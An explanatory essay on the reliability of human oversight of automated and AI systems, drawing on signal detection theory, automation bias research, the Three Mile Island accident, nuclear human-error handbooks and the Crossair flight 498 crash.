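# How reliably people can supervise AI systems that behave in counter-intuitive ways

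## What overseers do, and why unexpected behaviour makes the job harder

An overseer is a person who monitors an automated or AI system, approves what it does, and corrects or stops it when it does something wrong or dangerous. Operators in power-station control rooms do this work, as do pilots flying on autopilot, radiologists who read scans alongside a diagnostic program, and developers who review machine-written code. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk.

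The job has grown since the arrival of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. In the simplest case, the agent shows an approval prompt, a request for permission to carry out an action, and the overseer answers yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists further duties, including reviewing a plan before the agent starts, changing a proposed action and redirecting the agent mid-task. Amazon's agent service, for example, has one mode in which the user confirms an action and another in which the user takes back control to change the action's details or add context.

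### Notice, interpret, decide, act

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. The overseer has to notice a problem and interpret it in time to act.

A driver might follow a navigation app towards a bridge that closed last week. She may miss the closure sign because she is looking at the screen, or see it but think it refers to a side street. She may understand the sign but drive on because the app has been right every day for a year. Or she may decide to turn off only after passing the last exit. She ends up at the closed bridge in each case, but the remedies differ. A larger sign would help a driver who missed it, but not one who trusts the app more than the sign.

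Gaube and colleagues attach conditions to these steps. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it, read it correctly, and have the authority and skill to act on it. Some useful action must also still be possible. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) adds that an overseer needs self-control and the intention to do the job properly, besides power over the system and knowledge of the situation. Its example is someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, and a working stop button is then of little use.

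### Four kinds of counter-intuitive behaviour

People predict what a system will do next from a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. Counter-intuitive behaviour is behaviour that departs from what a competent person expects, whether it is right or wrong. Surprise is the reaction to an event that does not fit the current mental model, and a surprised overseer has to repair the model while the system keeps running. Four kinds of case are worth keeping apart:

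- A display or control works against expectation. Most people expect a clockwise turn of a knob to increase a value. Psychologists call an expectation that most of a group shares a population stereotype. If a heater's knob works the other way round, someone who wants less heat will turn it up, most likely when in a hurry.

- The trained response is wrong for the situation. Drivers who learned on older cars pump the brake pedal on a slippery road. In a car with anti-lock brakes they should press hard and hold.

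- The machine's recommendation is right but looks wrong. A navigation app directs a driver off an empty motorway and onto a slow lane because of a crash two miles ahead, which the driver cannot see. Overruling the app makes the journey worse.

- The machine fails at something easy after succeeding at something hard. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that leading AI systems had reached gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet still struggled to count the objects in an image. They call such performance "jagged".

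A manager who has seen a person do the hard work well can skip checking the easy part, because someone who can solve olympiad problems can also count. This inference fails for AI systems with jagged performance, which may do the hard part well and make an error in the easy part. Later models may no longer have trouble counting, but overseers then have to find the next weakness.

Different kinds of unexpected behaviour call for conflicting advice. Telling overseers to trust their own judgement helps them catch obvious mistakes, but it does harm when the system is right for reasons they cannot see. Sterz and colleagues cite research showing that people both miss wrong outputs and override accurate ones.

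### Reliability as a rate

No overseer is simply reliable or unreliable. Reliability is a rate, and it takes two numbers to describe it. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the overseer detects and stops. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the overseer stops needlessly. (Reactor engineers look at the matter from the side of failure and estimate a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion.)

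Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful. The overseer catches 80% of the harmful actions and mistakenly flags 4% of the harmless ones.

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless actions | about 40 | about 955 | 995 |

The overseer misses one harmful action and stops the agent about 44 times, but about 40 of those stops are needless. Even a false alarm rate that sounds low produces this many needless stops, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. The rarity of harm can also lower the catch rate, since people tend to miss more of what they seldom see.

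The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of such work. This overseer decides correctly on 95.9% of the actions, but a colleague who approves everything without looking scores 99.5% and prevents no harm. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes the standard solution, which is to separate how well a person can tell two sorts of item apart (discriminability) from how much evidence the person requires before raising the alarm (the criterion). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same distinction to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

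In the simplest version of the theory, discriminability is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the overseer in the table, d′ is about 2.6. Now suppose the forty needless stops annoy everyone, and the overseer becomes more lenient until the false alarm rate is 1%. If d′ stays the same, the catch rate falls to about 60%. There are now ten needless stops, and two harmful actions get through. To catch 95% of the harmful actions, the same person would have to stop about 17% of the harmless ones, some 170 in all.

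A warning that makes people more suspicious only moves them along this curve. Training or a better display can do more if it raises d′, because people can then catch more harmful items without making more needless stops. To tell the two effects apart, researchers have to test people on both harmful and harmless items, because someone who stops everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful ones.

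### Habit, workload and attention

A habitual response is an action that, after long practice, a familiar cue sets off with little deliberation. Habits make skilled people fast, but they can also lead to mistakes when conditions change, as when a driver pumps the brakes in a car with anti-lock brakes. Approval can become habitual too, so that after a few hundred harmless prompts, the sight of a prompt is enough to trigger the click. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss this as "approval fatigue" and point out that people do not easily switch from quick, routine thinking to slow deliberation in the middle of a task.

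Workload is the attention and time a task demands, compared with what the person has available. Checking a computer's work adds to it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operator still made the decisions and then had to check the computer too.

Overseers also struggle when they have too little to do. Drawing on Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plant managers used to deal with this by making operators log the readings, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

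Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or the absence of a warning, over other evidence. Complacency is the related tendency to check a system less than one should because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem that the system did not flag, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice. Experts showed both tendencies, as did novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The review predates AI agents, so it doesn't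 show whether training would help the people who supervise them, but it gives little reason to expect much from telling people to be careful.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly faulty (it failed the automatic checks) or silently faulty (it passed them). Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

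Participants seemed to become more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. In tasks immediately after a failure, they caught 12 of 24 silent defects. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Those eleven tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the difference remained after correcting for task difficulty. In earlier interviews by the same team, one regular AI user described this loss of attention: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

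People who were more skilled in the underlying work caught more of the silent defects. Beginners in Python caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect, so using such tools often does not by itself seem to teach people to check them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

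If knowledge of the work is what helps overseers, automation's effect on that knowledge matters. Bainbridge's paper on process plants and flight decks is the classic treatment. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when conditions become abnormal.

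Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than average and a lighter workload.

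Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need a sense of its present state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to respond quickly to a failure in an automatic system doesn't have time to do this.

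A company installs an automatic system because the system does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". A person cannot follow a computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She asks on what basis the operator can accept or reject those decisions if human judgement was not good enough for the job.

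On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly and the leading model of 2026 about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). The best model in late 2023 scored 39%. Oversight may still work, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one, but an expert's sense that an answer looks wrong is now weaker evidence that it is wrong.

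To help operators, Bainbridge recommended alarms, regular practice by hand or on a simulator, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of hiding a fault until it is out of control. She noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. She also found it odd to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

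Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies and examples from industry, and does not measure how fast skill fades. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer", and describe the evidence for this as still emerging. They also note that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that oversight requires, a problem Bainbridge foresaw for later generations of operators.

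### Changing the person or changing the task

Training changes the overseer, for instance through simulator practice or lessons on where a system tends to fail. Interface design changes what the overseer sees and must do, through features such as a clearer alarm, a control that moves the expected way, or a compulsory pause before an irreversible action. Gaube and colleagues see uses for both. An overseer who misses a warning sign may need a better display or more practice in spotting it, while one who misreads it may need clearer standards, an explanation or feedback on past cases.

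Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue that neither training nor interface tuning can fix oversight that depends on vigilance, because vigilance fades when a system is reliable. They would reserve certain steps of a procedure for people and prevent the software from proceeding without them, but they do not test this idea experimentally. A talk in NASA's online academy is more hopeful. It says that more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails, and that showing people what the system is doing can reduce those problems.

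The disagreement is partly about how much training and interface design can raise the share of harmful actions that people catch, how many needless stops they cause, and whether the gain lasts once the system has behaved well for months.

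## Three Mile Island and the handbook of operator error rates

The nuclear industry has tried both training and redesign on a large scale, mainly because of one accident. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partially melted down. It was the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. But the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's civil reactors. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. An automatic system began to replace it, but the operators reduced the flow because a rule from their training led them to think the reactor had too much water.

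### Why the water level rose

The reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, and pumps circulated the water through a closed loop. The pressurizer is a tank on this loop, with water in the lower part and steam above. Steam compresses easily, so it acts as a cushion when the water expands or contracts. If the tank fills completely with water, the cushion is gone and a small change in temperature can cause a damaging jump in pressure. Operators call filling the tank this way "going solid", and they learn to avoid it.

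No instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core. Operators judged it from the water level in the pressurizer, which they had been trained to watch carefully. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains the rule that a high enough level meant the reactor had enough water and a low level meant it needed more. The rule works in normal operation because the rest of the loop is full, so any gain or loss of water changes the pressurizer level. It also works for a leak in most of the pipes, because water drains from the pressurizer to replace what has escaped.

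It does not work for a leak at the top of the pressurizer. Shortly before 4 a.m., while some of the crew were repairing a minor part of the plant, the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the loop rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to release steam. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

Steam escaping through the valve lowered the pressure in the tank, and water from the loop flowed up towards the opening. As the pressure kept falling, some of the hot water in the loop turned to steam, which takes up far more room than water, and pushed still more water into the tank. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing coolant. Similarly, when a person opens a shaken bottle of lemonade, foam climbs up the neck although the bottle is losing liquid.

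The emergency pumps had come on automatically, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators were conditioned to hold the pressurizer at a specified water level and were worried that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods that day, and it suffered severe damage. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

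### What the control room showed

A light on the control panel indicated that the power that opened the relief valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light only showed the signal sent to the valve, and nothing on the panel clearly showed whether it had closed. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of the cooling system's capacity.

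Alarms rang and warning lights flashed, but the operators did not recognise that they had a loss-of-coolant accident. When the trouble began, closed valves had also cut off both lines of the backup water supply to the steam generators, according to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979).

The operators had evidence that pointed to a leak. Physics Today, reporting on the commission's findings, noted that the level indicator was probably reading correctly. The combination of falling pressure and constant coolant temperature after the emergency pumps came on should have alerted the crew, but they did not realise their mistake for more than four hours. To see the leak, they would have had to combine two readings and give up the rule that a full pressurizer meant a full reactor, whereas the level was a single reading that fit both the rule and the indicator light.

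The operators responded as they had been trained to, which was wrong for the situation, and overruled an automatic system whose correct response looked wrong to them. General advice to distrust the automation would not have helped, because they were already overruling it. Closer attention to the pressurizer would not have helped either, because they were already watching it as they had learned to do.

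Other investigators had called "operator error" the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the operators could have prevented the damage, but it did not think this explained why the damage happened. It found that the plant's managers and engineers also had difficulty analysing events, and that the NRC had concentrated on accidents involving large pipe breaks. If people with more training and under less immediate pressure were also confused, a more careful operator might not have done much better.

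### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before the accident, plants mostly wrote their emergency procedures for particular events, such as a burst pipe. Operators had to work out which event they were facing before they could choose the right procedure, so a crew that did not recognise a loss of coolant had no reason to open the instructions for one.

After the accident, American plants rewrote their procedures around symptoms, which operators can measure without knowing the cause. Operators check whether the coolant is safely below its boiling point, whether heat is leaving the reactor and whether there is enough water. If a reading is outside its limits, they act on it, whatever the cause. These procedures typically allow a crew to reduce emergency cooling only if several conditions hold, including an adequate pressurizer level, stable or rising pressure and coolant well below boiling.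 They would not have allowed the crew at Three Mile Island to reduce it, because the pressure was falling even though the pressurizer level was adequate.

These procedures may also reduce stress. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) suggested that much of an operator's stress in an emergency comes from being unable to diagnose the cause.

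Plants also added indicators of the relief valve's actual position, meters that show how close the coolant is to boiling, and screens that gather the main safety readings in one place. They built full simulators, which are working copies of a control room where crews rehearse accidents. Operators had trained on simulators before, but Swain and Guttmann wrote that operators rarely got further practice once they were assigned to a plant. Swain and Guttmann strongly disagreed with some plant staff, who believed that an operator kept a skill as long as he had performed the task at his last simulator session, even if that was many months ago.

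The handbook suggests that frequent practice could work. In one of its examples, a crew had rehearsed a sequence of actions so well that the estimated chance of carrying it out wrongly was essentially zero, provided that someone had correctly decided to start it. The crew at Three Mile Island had no trouble working the pumps but made the wrong decision about them.

### How well the remedies worked

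Plants changed their procedures, training and displays over the same years, and serious accidents are rare, so there is little direct evidence of what each change achieved.

One indication comes from SPAR-H, a method that the NRC uses to estimate how likely operators are to make a mistake. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for NRC staff, set out its figures. The starting point for an error of diagnosis is 1 in 100, and the analyst then multiplies this by a factor for each condition:

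| Condition | Multiplier for errors of diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Procedures based on symptoms | 0.5 |
| A high level of training or experience | 0.5 |
| A low level of training or experience | 10 |
| A poor display | 10 |
| A missing or misleading display | 50 |

A misleading display raises the estimated error rate from 1% to 50%. Symptom-based procedures and a high level of training together bring it down only to 12.5%. The calculation shows that the method's designers expected a misleading display to do much more harm than good procedures and training could undo. It does not measure what the reforms achieved, because experts assigned the multipliers.

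Simulator examinations provide actual counts of operator failures. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, a 1995 study for the NRC by Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, collected results from the examinations that licensed operators take to requalify. The operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or about 1.1%, which is a good result for simulated emergencies. However, people taking an examination know that something is about to go wrong. The study also had no comparison group with less training or older procedures, and it drew no direct inference about real accidents.

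Kelly and Boring also reproduce a 2002 analysis of 37 events at working plants. Among the errors, inadequate procedures appear 19 times, inadequate knowledge or training 14 times, and ineffective indications of an abnormal condition only once. Better displays may have removed much of that last problem, but the count covers only events in which something went wrong, and there is no matching count from before 1979.

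Symptom-based procedures still require some diagnosis. In one of the course's exercises, a crew has to move from the general procedure for a reactor shutdown to a special one for coolant leaking outside the containment building. The cue is a radiation alarm in another building, and the students have to estimate how likely the operators are to miss the change of procedure. The people who write the procedures do much of the diagnosis in advance, but the operators have to notice which branch applies. If the writers did not foresee the accident, there may be no suitable branch.

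### A handbook of human error

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote the handbook at Sandia Laboratories, a US government research centre. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) shows that the project was already two years old by then, so it was not a response to the Three Mile Island accident, although the handbook's 1980 draft discusses the accident. The final version came out in 1983. Engineers usually call its method THERP, short for "technique for human error rate prediction".

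An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a meter or closing a valve, and looks up a human error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts the figures for stress, skill and the influence of one step on the next, and combines them into an estimate for the whole job.

The basic figures include errors that people go on to correct. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a driver who has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to put the key in upside down. A driver who starts the car three times a day will do this about once a month, but will always notice and turn the key over. An error probability of 1% can therefore be harmless or very dangerous, depending on whether the mistake is obvious and easy to undo.

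### Controls that work the wrong way round

Swain and Guttmann begin their discussion of population stereotypes with the light switch, which Americans expect to flip up to turn the light on and Europeans expect to flip down. The letter C on a tap means "cold" in the United States but *caliente*, or hot, in Mexico.

They make three claims about designs that go against a strong expectation. Such designs produce a relatively high rate of error. Even extensive training seldom changes the expectation completely. Under stress, people tend to go back to it. Their estimates for turning a control in the wrong direction reflect these claims:

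| Situation | Estimated error probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The control moves as people expect | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| It violates a strong stereotype, in normal conditions | 0.05 (1 in 20) | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| It violates a strong stereotype, under high stress | 0.5 (1 in 2) | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Reversing the control makes an error a hundred times as likely, and high stress makes it ten times as likely again. With a control that has only two directions, an operator with an error probability of 0.5 might as well toss a coin. These are estimates for people who work in the plant, so some training is already assumed. (Cockpit designers face a related problem with attitude displays, the instruments that show how an aircraft is tilted.)

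If the figures are right, they support changing the control rather than the operator. The handbook derives them partly from three older collections of error data, which it reviews and adjusts for nuclear plants. The evidence on severe stress comes from other fields. In one study, researchers interviewed crews of B-50 bombers who had survived emergencies in flight. The 153 aircraft commanders reported 2,450 critical actions, of which 360, or 15%, had failed to improve the situation or had made it worse. The researchers could not interview crews who had died, so the true rate was probably higher. The total also covers only the actions that people remembered and reported, not every occasion on which they could have made a mistake.

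In another study, the army tried to convince 20 soldiers on a flight that their aircraft was about to crash into the sea, and had them fill in forms. Five saw through the deception. The other 15 did significantly worse on the forms than soldiers on an ordinary flight. Both studies suggest that fear for one's life impairs performance, but neither tested whether people turn a reversed control the wrong way.

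Too little stress also raises error rates in the handbook. Swain and Guttmann double the error probability for someone who is bored and barely alert, and they count a job as boring if it is too easy for a highly qualified person.

### Alarms

One alarm on its own is very hard to miss. Swain and Guttmann put the chance that an operator fails to respond to it at 1 in 10,000. The chance of missing any particular alarm rises steeply when others sound at about the same time:

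| Alarms sounding together | Chance of missing a given alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 11 to 15 | 10% |
| 21 to 40 | 20% |
| More than 40 | 25% |

When ten alarms sound at once, an operator is 500 times as likely to miss a given one as when it sounds alone. The last figure in the table is little more than a guess, since it ranges from 2.5% to 99.9%. But if the table is even roughly right, adding an alarm can make a control room less safe, because the new alarm competes with the old ones for the operator's attention whenever several things go wrong at once.

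Interruptions also make errors more likely. Suppose an operator silences an alarm, which also stops its light from blinking, and is then called away before dealing with it. Swain and Guttmann put the chance that he fails to return to it at 0.1% if he is free again within a minute, and at 95% if it takes longer. The light is still on, but it no longer attracts attention. A designer could make the alarm repeat until someone fixes the problem, but it is hard to see how training would help.

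During some maintenance jobs, an alarm sounds repeatedly as technicians make adjustments, and operators get used to turning it off without reading it. The handbook estimates that they are ten times as likely to miss a real alarm at these times. People who are repeatedly asked to approve an AI system's actions can similarly get used to approving them without reading the prompts.

### The second checker

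Many organisations respond to a missed error by adding another person to check. How much this helps depends first on how that person checks. Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone checking another person's work misses 20% of errors without written material and 10% with a checklist or written procedure. The checker misses 5% in a special, one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice, and 1% in a hands-on check that requires taking measurements. The catch rate therefore rises from 80% to 99% as checking becomes more active.

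Checklists also help less in practice than in theory. Swain and Guttmann estimate that people use them properly only half the time. A typical misuse is to carry out several steps and then tick them all off together. Some reviewers of the draft thought even this estimate was too optimistic.

The value of another checker also depends on whether the two people's mistakes are independent. If each misses an error with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it with probability p × p. In reality the second person may trust the first, or may look at the same misleading display. The handbook therefore gives formulas for the chance that the second checker fails when the first has already failed:

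- low dependence: (1 + 19p)/20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6p)/7
- high dependence: (1 + p)/2

Each formula is a weighted average. At high dependence, the second checker repeats the first one's failure half the time and otherwise has the usual chance p of failing. The second checker repeats the failure one time in seven at moderate dependence and one time in twenty at low dependence.

If p = 0.5, each checker alone would miss half of all errors. Out of 100 errors, the first checker would miss 50. An independent second checker would miss 25 of those 50, a moderately dependent one about 29 (4/7, or about 57%), and a highly dependent one between 37 and 38 (75%).

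The loss is much greater when the checkers are good:

| Chance that one checker misses an error | Both miss it, if independent | At moderate dependence | At high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 29% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.5% |

If two people each miss 1% of errors, high dependence between them makes it about fifty times as likely that both miss the same error as it would be if they worked independently. A manager who multiplies their individual error rates would badly overestimate how safe it is to rely on the pair.

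Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence when several people check one person's routine work in turn, and they give no credit for more than two checkers. They also assume high dependence when one person reads out the steps and checks while another carries them out. SPAR-H keeps the same formulas and adds rules for choosing the level of dependence. When the same crew does two tasks in the same place and close together in time, the analyst has to assume that a failure on one means a failure on the other. With a different crew, dependence is normally moderate at most, and low if some time has passed. So a plant would have to bring in someone from outside the crew, preferably later, to get real value from another checker.

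The weights of one half, one seventh and one twentieth are conventions. Swain and Guttmann urge analysts to use the formulas only where there are no data from the actual workplace.

### How far to trust the numbers

Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that "hardly any" error probabilities for nuclear plant tasks had been recorded, and that the most relevant kinds of data were generally the hardest to find. For many figures they relied on the opinions of two or three experts who knew the task well.

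Their estimate for misreading a dial shows how this worked. British naval petty officers made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, a rate of 2.4%, where an error meant being wrong by more than one digit. Operators seldom need such precision, and other experiments suggested that a slightly looser standard would cut errors by a factor of ten, to 0.24%. The handbook uses 0.3% to allow for people who read the dial from further away. Each step is reasonable, but the published figure is about an eighth of the measured rate.

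The handbook was the most detailed collection of operator error rates of its time, but it has no figure for errors of judgement because there were too few recorded cases to calculate one. Swain and Guttmann add that people sometimes blame an operator's judgement when he was following an inappropriate procedure that his training had overemphasised. This is a fair description of what happened at Three Mile Island, so the handbook had no error rate for the mistake that damaged the core.

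Gore and colleagues partly tested the handbook's method by applying ASEP, Swain's simplified 1987 version of THERP, to tasks from the simulator examinations and comparing its estimates with the operators' results. On average, the estimates were about twice the actual failure rate. Small estimates were close to the actual rates, but large ones were considerably too high. Tasks with higher estimates tended to have higher failure rates, so the method distinguished harder tasks from easier ones to some extent. The test did not examine reversed controls or floods of alarms separately, but it is a reason to be careful with the handbook's largest figures, such as the 50% for a reversed control under stress.

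Later methods support the direction of these claims more than their size. HEART, a method from 1986, multiplies the estimated error probability for tasks in which people have to unlearn one technique and apply an opposing one. This fits the handbook's view that old habits continue to interfere after retraining. SPAR-H took its error probabilities from THERP, so its agreement with THERP on many points is not independent confirmation.

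The NRC has since tried to base such estimates on better data. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. They collected results from working plants, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, along with some expert judgement, and sorted them into 27 tables. Separate tables cover training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, and the dependence of one action on another.

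Their method also changes which conditions matter most. It derives the basic error probability from how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Training, procedures and control design then raise or lower that figure. At Three Mile Island the operators faced an unfamiliar kind of leak and an indicator that misled them about the valve, so an analyst using this method would start from a high chance of error before considering their training.

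## A cockpit display that moves the unexpected way

The handbook's figures for controls that work against expectation rest partly on expert judgement, but aviation researchers have measured a similar error directly. In cloud or darkness, pilots cannot reliably feel whether the aircraft is level, so they depend on the attitude indicator, an instrument that shows whether the nose is up or down and how far the wings are tilted. Its two designs show the same tilt in opposite ways. A pilot who learned on one and reads the other in a hurry may steer further into the tilt instead of out of it.

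### Two pictures of the same turn

The Western design imitates the view through the windscreen. The aircraft symbol stays fixed in the centre and the horizon line moves behind it, tilting to the right when the aircraft banks to the left. The Soviet design shows the aircraft from behind, against a horizon line that stays level. The symbol's left wing drops when the aircraft banks to the left.

| Actual position | Western display | Soviet display |
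|---|---|---|
| Banked left | Horizon line is low on the right | Aircraft symbol is low on the left |
| Banked right | Horizon line is low on the left | Aircraft symbol is low on the right |

At a glance, a right bank on a Western display therefore looks like a left bank on a Soviet one. For a pilot trained on the Soviet design, the error can unfold like this:

1. The aircraft banks to the right, and the horizon line on the Western display slopes down to the left.
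2. The pilot takes the sloping line for the wings and concludes that the left wing is low.
3. To raise it, the pilot turns the control wheel to the right, and the aircraft rolls further right.
4. The line now slopes more steeply, so the left wing seems to be dropping, and the pilot turns the wheel harder.

If the bank becomes steep enough, the wings no longer hold the aircraft up. The nose drops and the aircraft enters a spiral dive.

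The Western display is realistic, since the real horizon does appear to tilt. Soviet designers, who adopted theirs in the 1950s, argued that people unconsciously use the ground as their fixed point because they spend most of their lives on it. Western psychologists have a similar idea, the "principle of the moving part", that people try to control whichever part of a display moves and treat the rest as background. On a Western display the horizon moves, but the pilot does not control it.

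In the late 1960s, Soviet manufacturers began fitting the Western design to new airliners to make them easier to export. Russian investigators later told Switzerland's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of 18 spiral dives between then and spring 2000, all in aircraft with Western displays and crews trained on Eastern ones. Fifteen ended in accidents. In the three cases where the crew recovered, the aircraft also had Eastern indicators. There is no matching count for crews trained on Western displays, so the figures do not show how much the change of design added to the risk.

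The Russians also tested how quickly pilots trained on the Eastern display could recognise an aircraft's attitude on Eastern and Western displays. After one second, 98% could do so on an Eastern display, but only 32% of the same pilots could on a Western one. The Swiss investigators do not state how many pilots took part. The study had no group trained on Western displays, so its results don't separate the effect of familiarity from that of design.

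### Crossair flight 498

On the evening of 10 January 2000, a Saab 340B of the Swiss airline Crossair took off from Zurich for Dresden. It crashed in a field 2 minutes and 17 seconds after starting its take-off run, killing all ten people on board. The investigators found no technical fault that influenced the accident.

The captain, a Moldovan, had spent the first 20 years of his career in the Soviet training system. For ten of those years he dusted crops, flying by sight. He first learned to fly on instruments in the Antonov An-24, which has the Soviet display. In 1997 he converted to the Saab in four months. The Russian airline Aeroflot usually took more than twelve months to convert its pilots to Western aircraft, and then had them fly as first officers before they could become captains.

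Nobody taught the captain how Eastern and Western instruments differ. Crossair, which ran the conversion course, did not know about the difference, and the investigators noted that few people in Western aviation did. The captain did have experience with the Western display, having flown the Saab for 1,870 hours.

The controller told the crew to turn left towards a radio beacon. The first officer entered the beacon into the flight computer without specifying a direction, so the computer chose the shorter turn, which was to the right. The captain, who was flying by hand in cloud, followed a steering symbol on his display out of a left turn and into a right one.

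| Seconds before impact | Bank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Nearly level | The controller tells the crew to turn left |
| 42 | 17° left | The computer's new route takes effect |
| 35 | Level | The aircraft keeps rolling to the right |
| 27 | 31° right | The captain calmly asks for climb power |
| 24 to 17 | About 40° right | The captain holds the bank roughly steady |
| 15 | 58° right | The first officer says "we should left" |
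| 12 | 66° right | The captain mutters something unclear |
| 5 | 137° right | The aircraft is in a spiral dive |
| 3 | 98° right | The first officer shouts "left" repeatedly |

The captain had several reasons to believe he was still turning left. He had heard the instruction to turn left, and the course needle on his display had swung left. Once the bank was steep, the horizon line sloped down to the left, like the wings on a Soviet display in a left turn. The steering symbol also leaned left, correctly indicating that he should now roll left. The compass card was turning anticlockwise, which indicates a right turn on a Western compass but a left turn on a Soviet one.

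He had also lost some protection he was used to. Soviet airliners had an alarm, with separate lamps for left and right, for banks of more than 30°, which the Saab lacked. Soviet crews also practised a drill in which the other pilot called out the direction of the roll and took control if there was no reaction. Crossair had no defined calls for this situation. The first officer's remark was about the route, and he was so busy with other tasks that he could watch the aircraft's attitude for only about ten seconds of the flight.

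The investigators concluded, "with a probability bordering on certainty", that the captain had lost his spatial orientation. They were far less sure why, and listed his return to an earlier way of reading the display only among the factors that "may have contributed". He had traces of a sedative in his body, but they could neither prove nor rule out that it had affected him. They also criticised his decision not to use the autopilot. The flight recorder shows that he moved the controls both ways, though mostly to the right, which could mean he was following an old rule or trying things at random. AIN's *Avionics confusion had hand in Crossair Saab 340 accident* reports that Crossair's former chief executive, Moritz Suter, objected to the investigators' conclusions.

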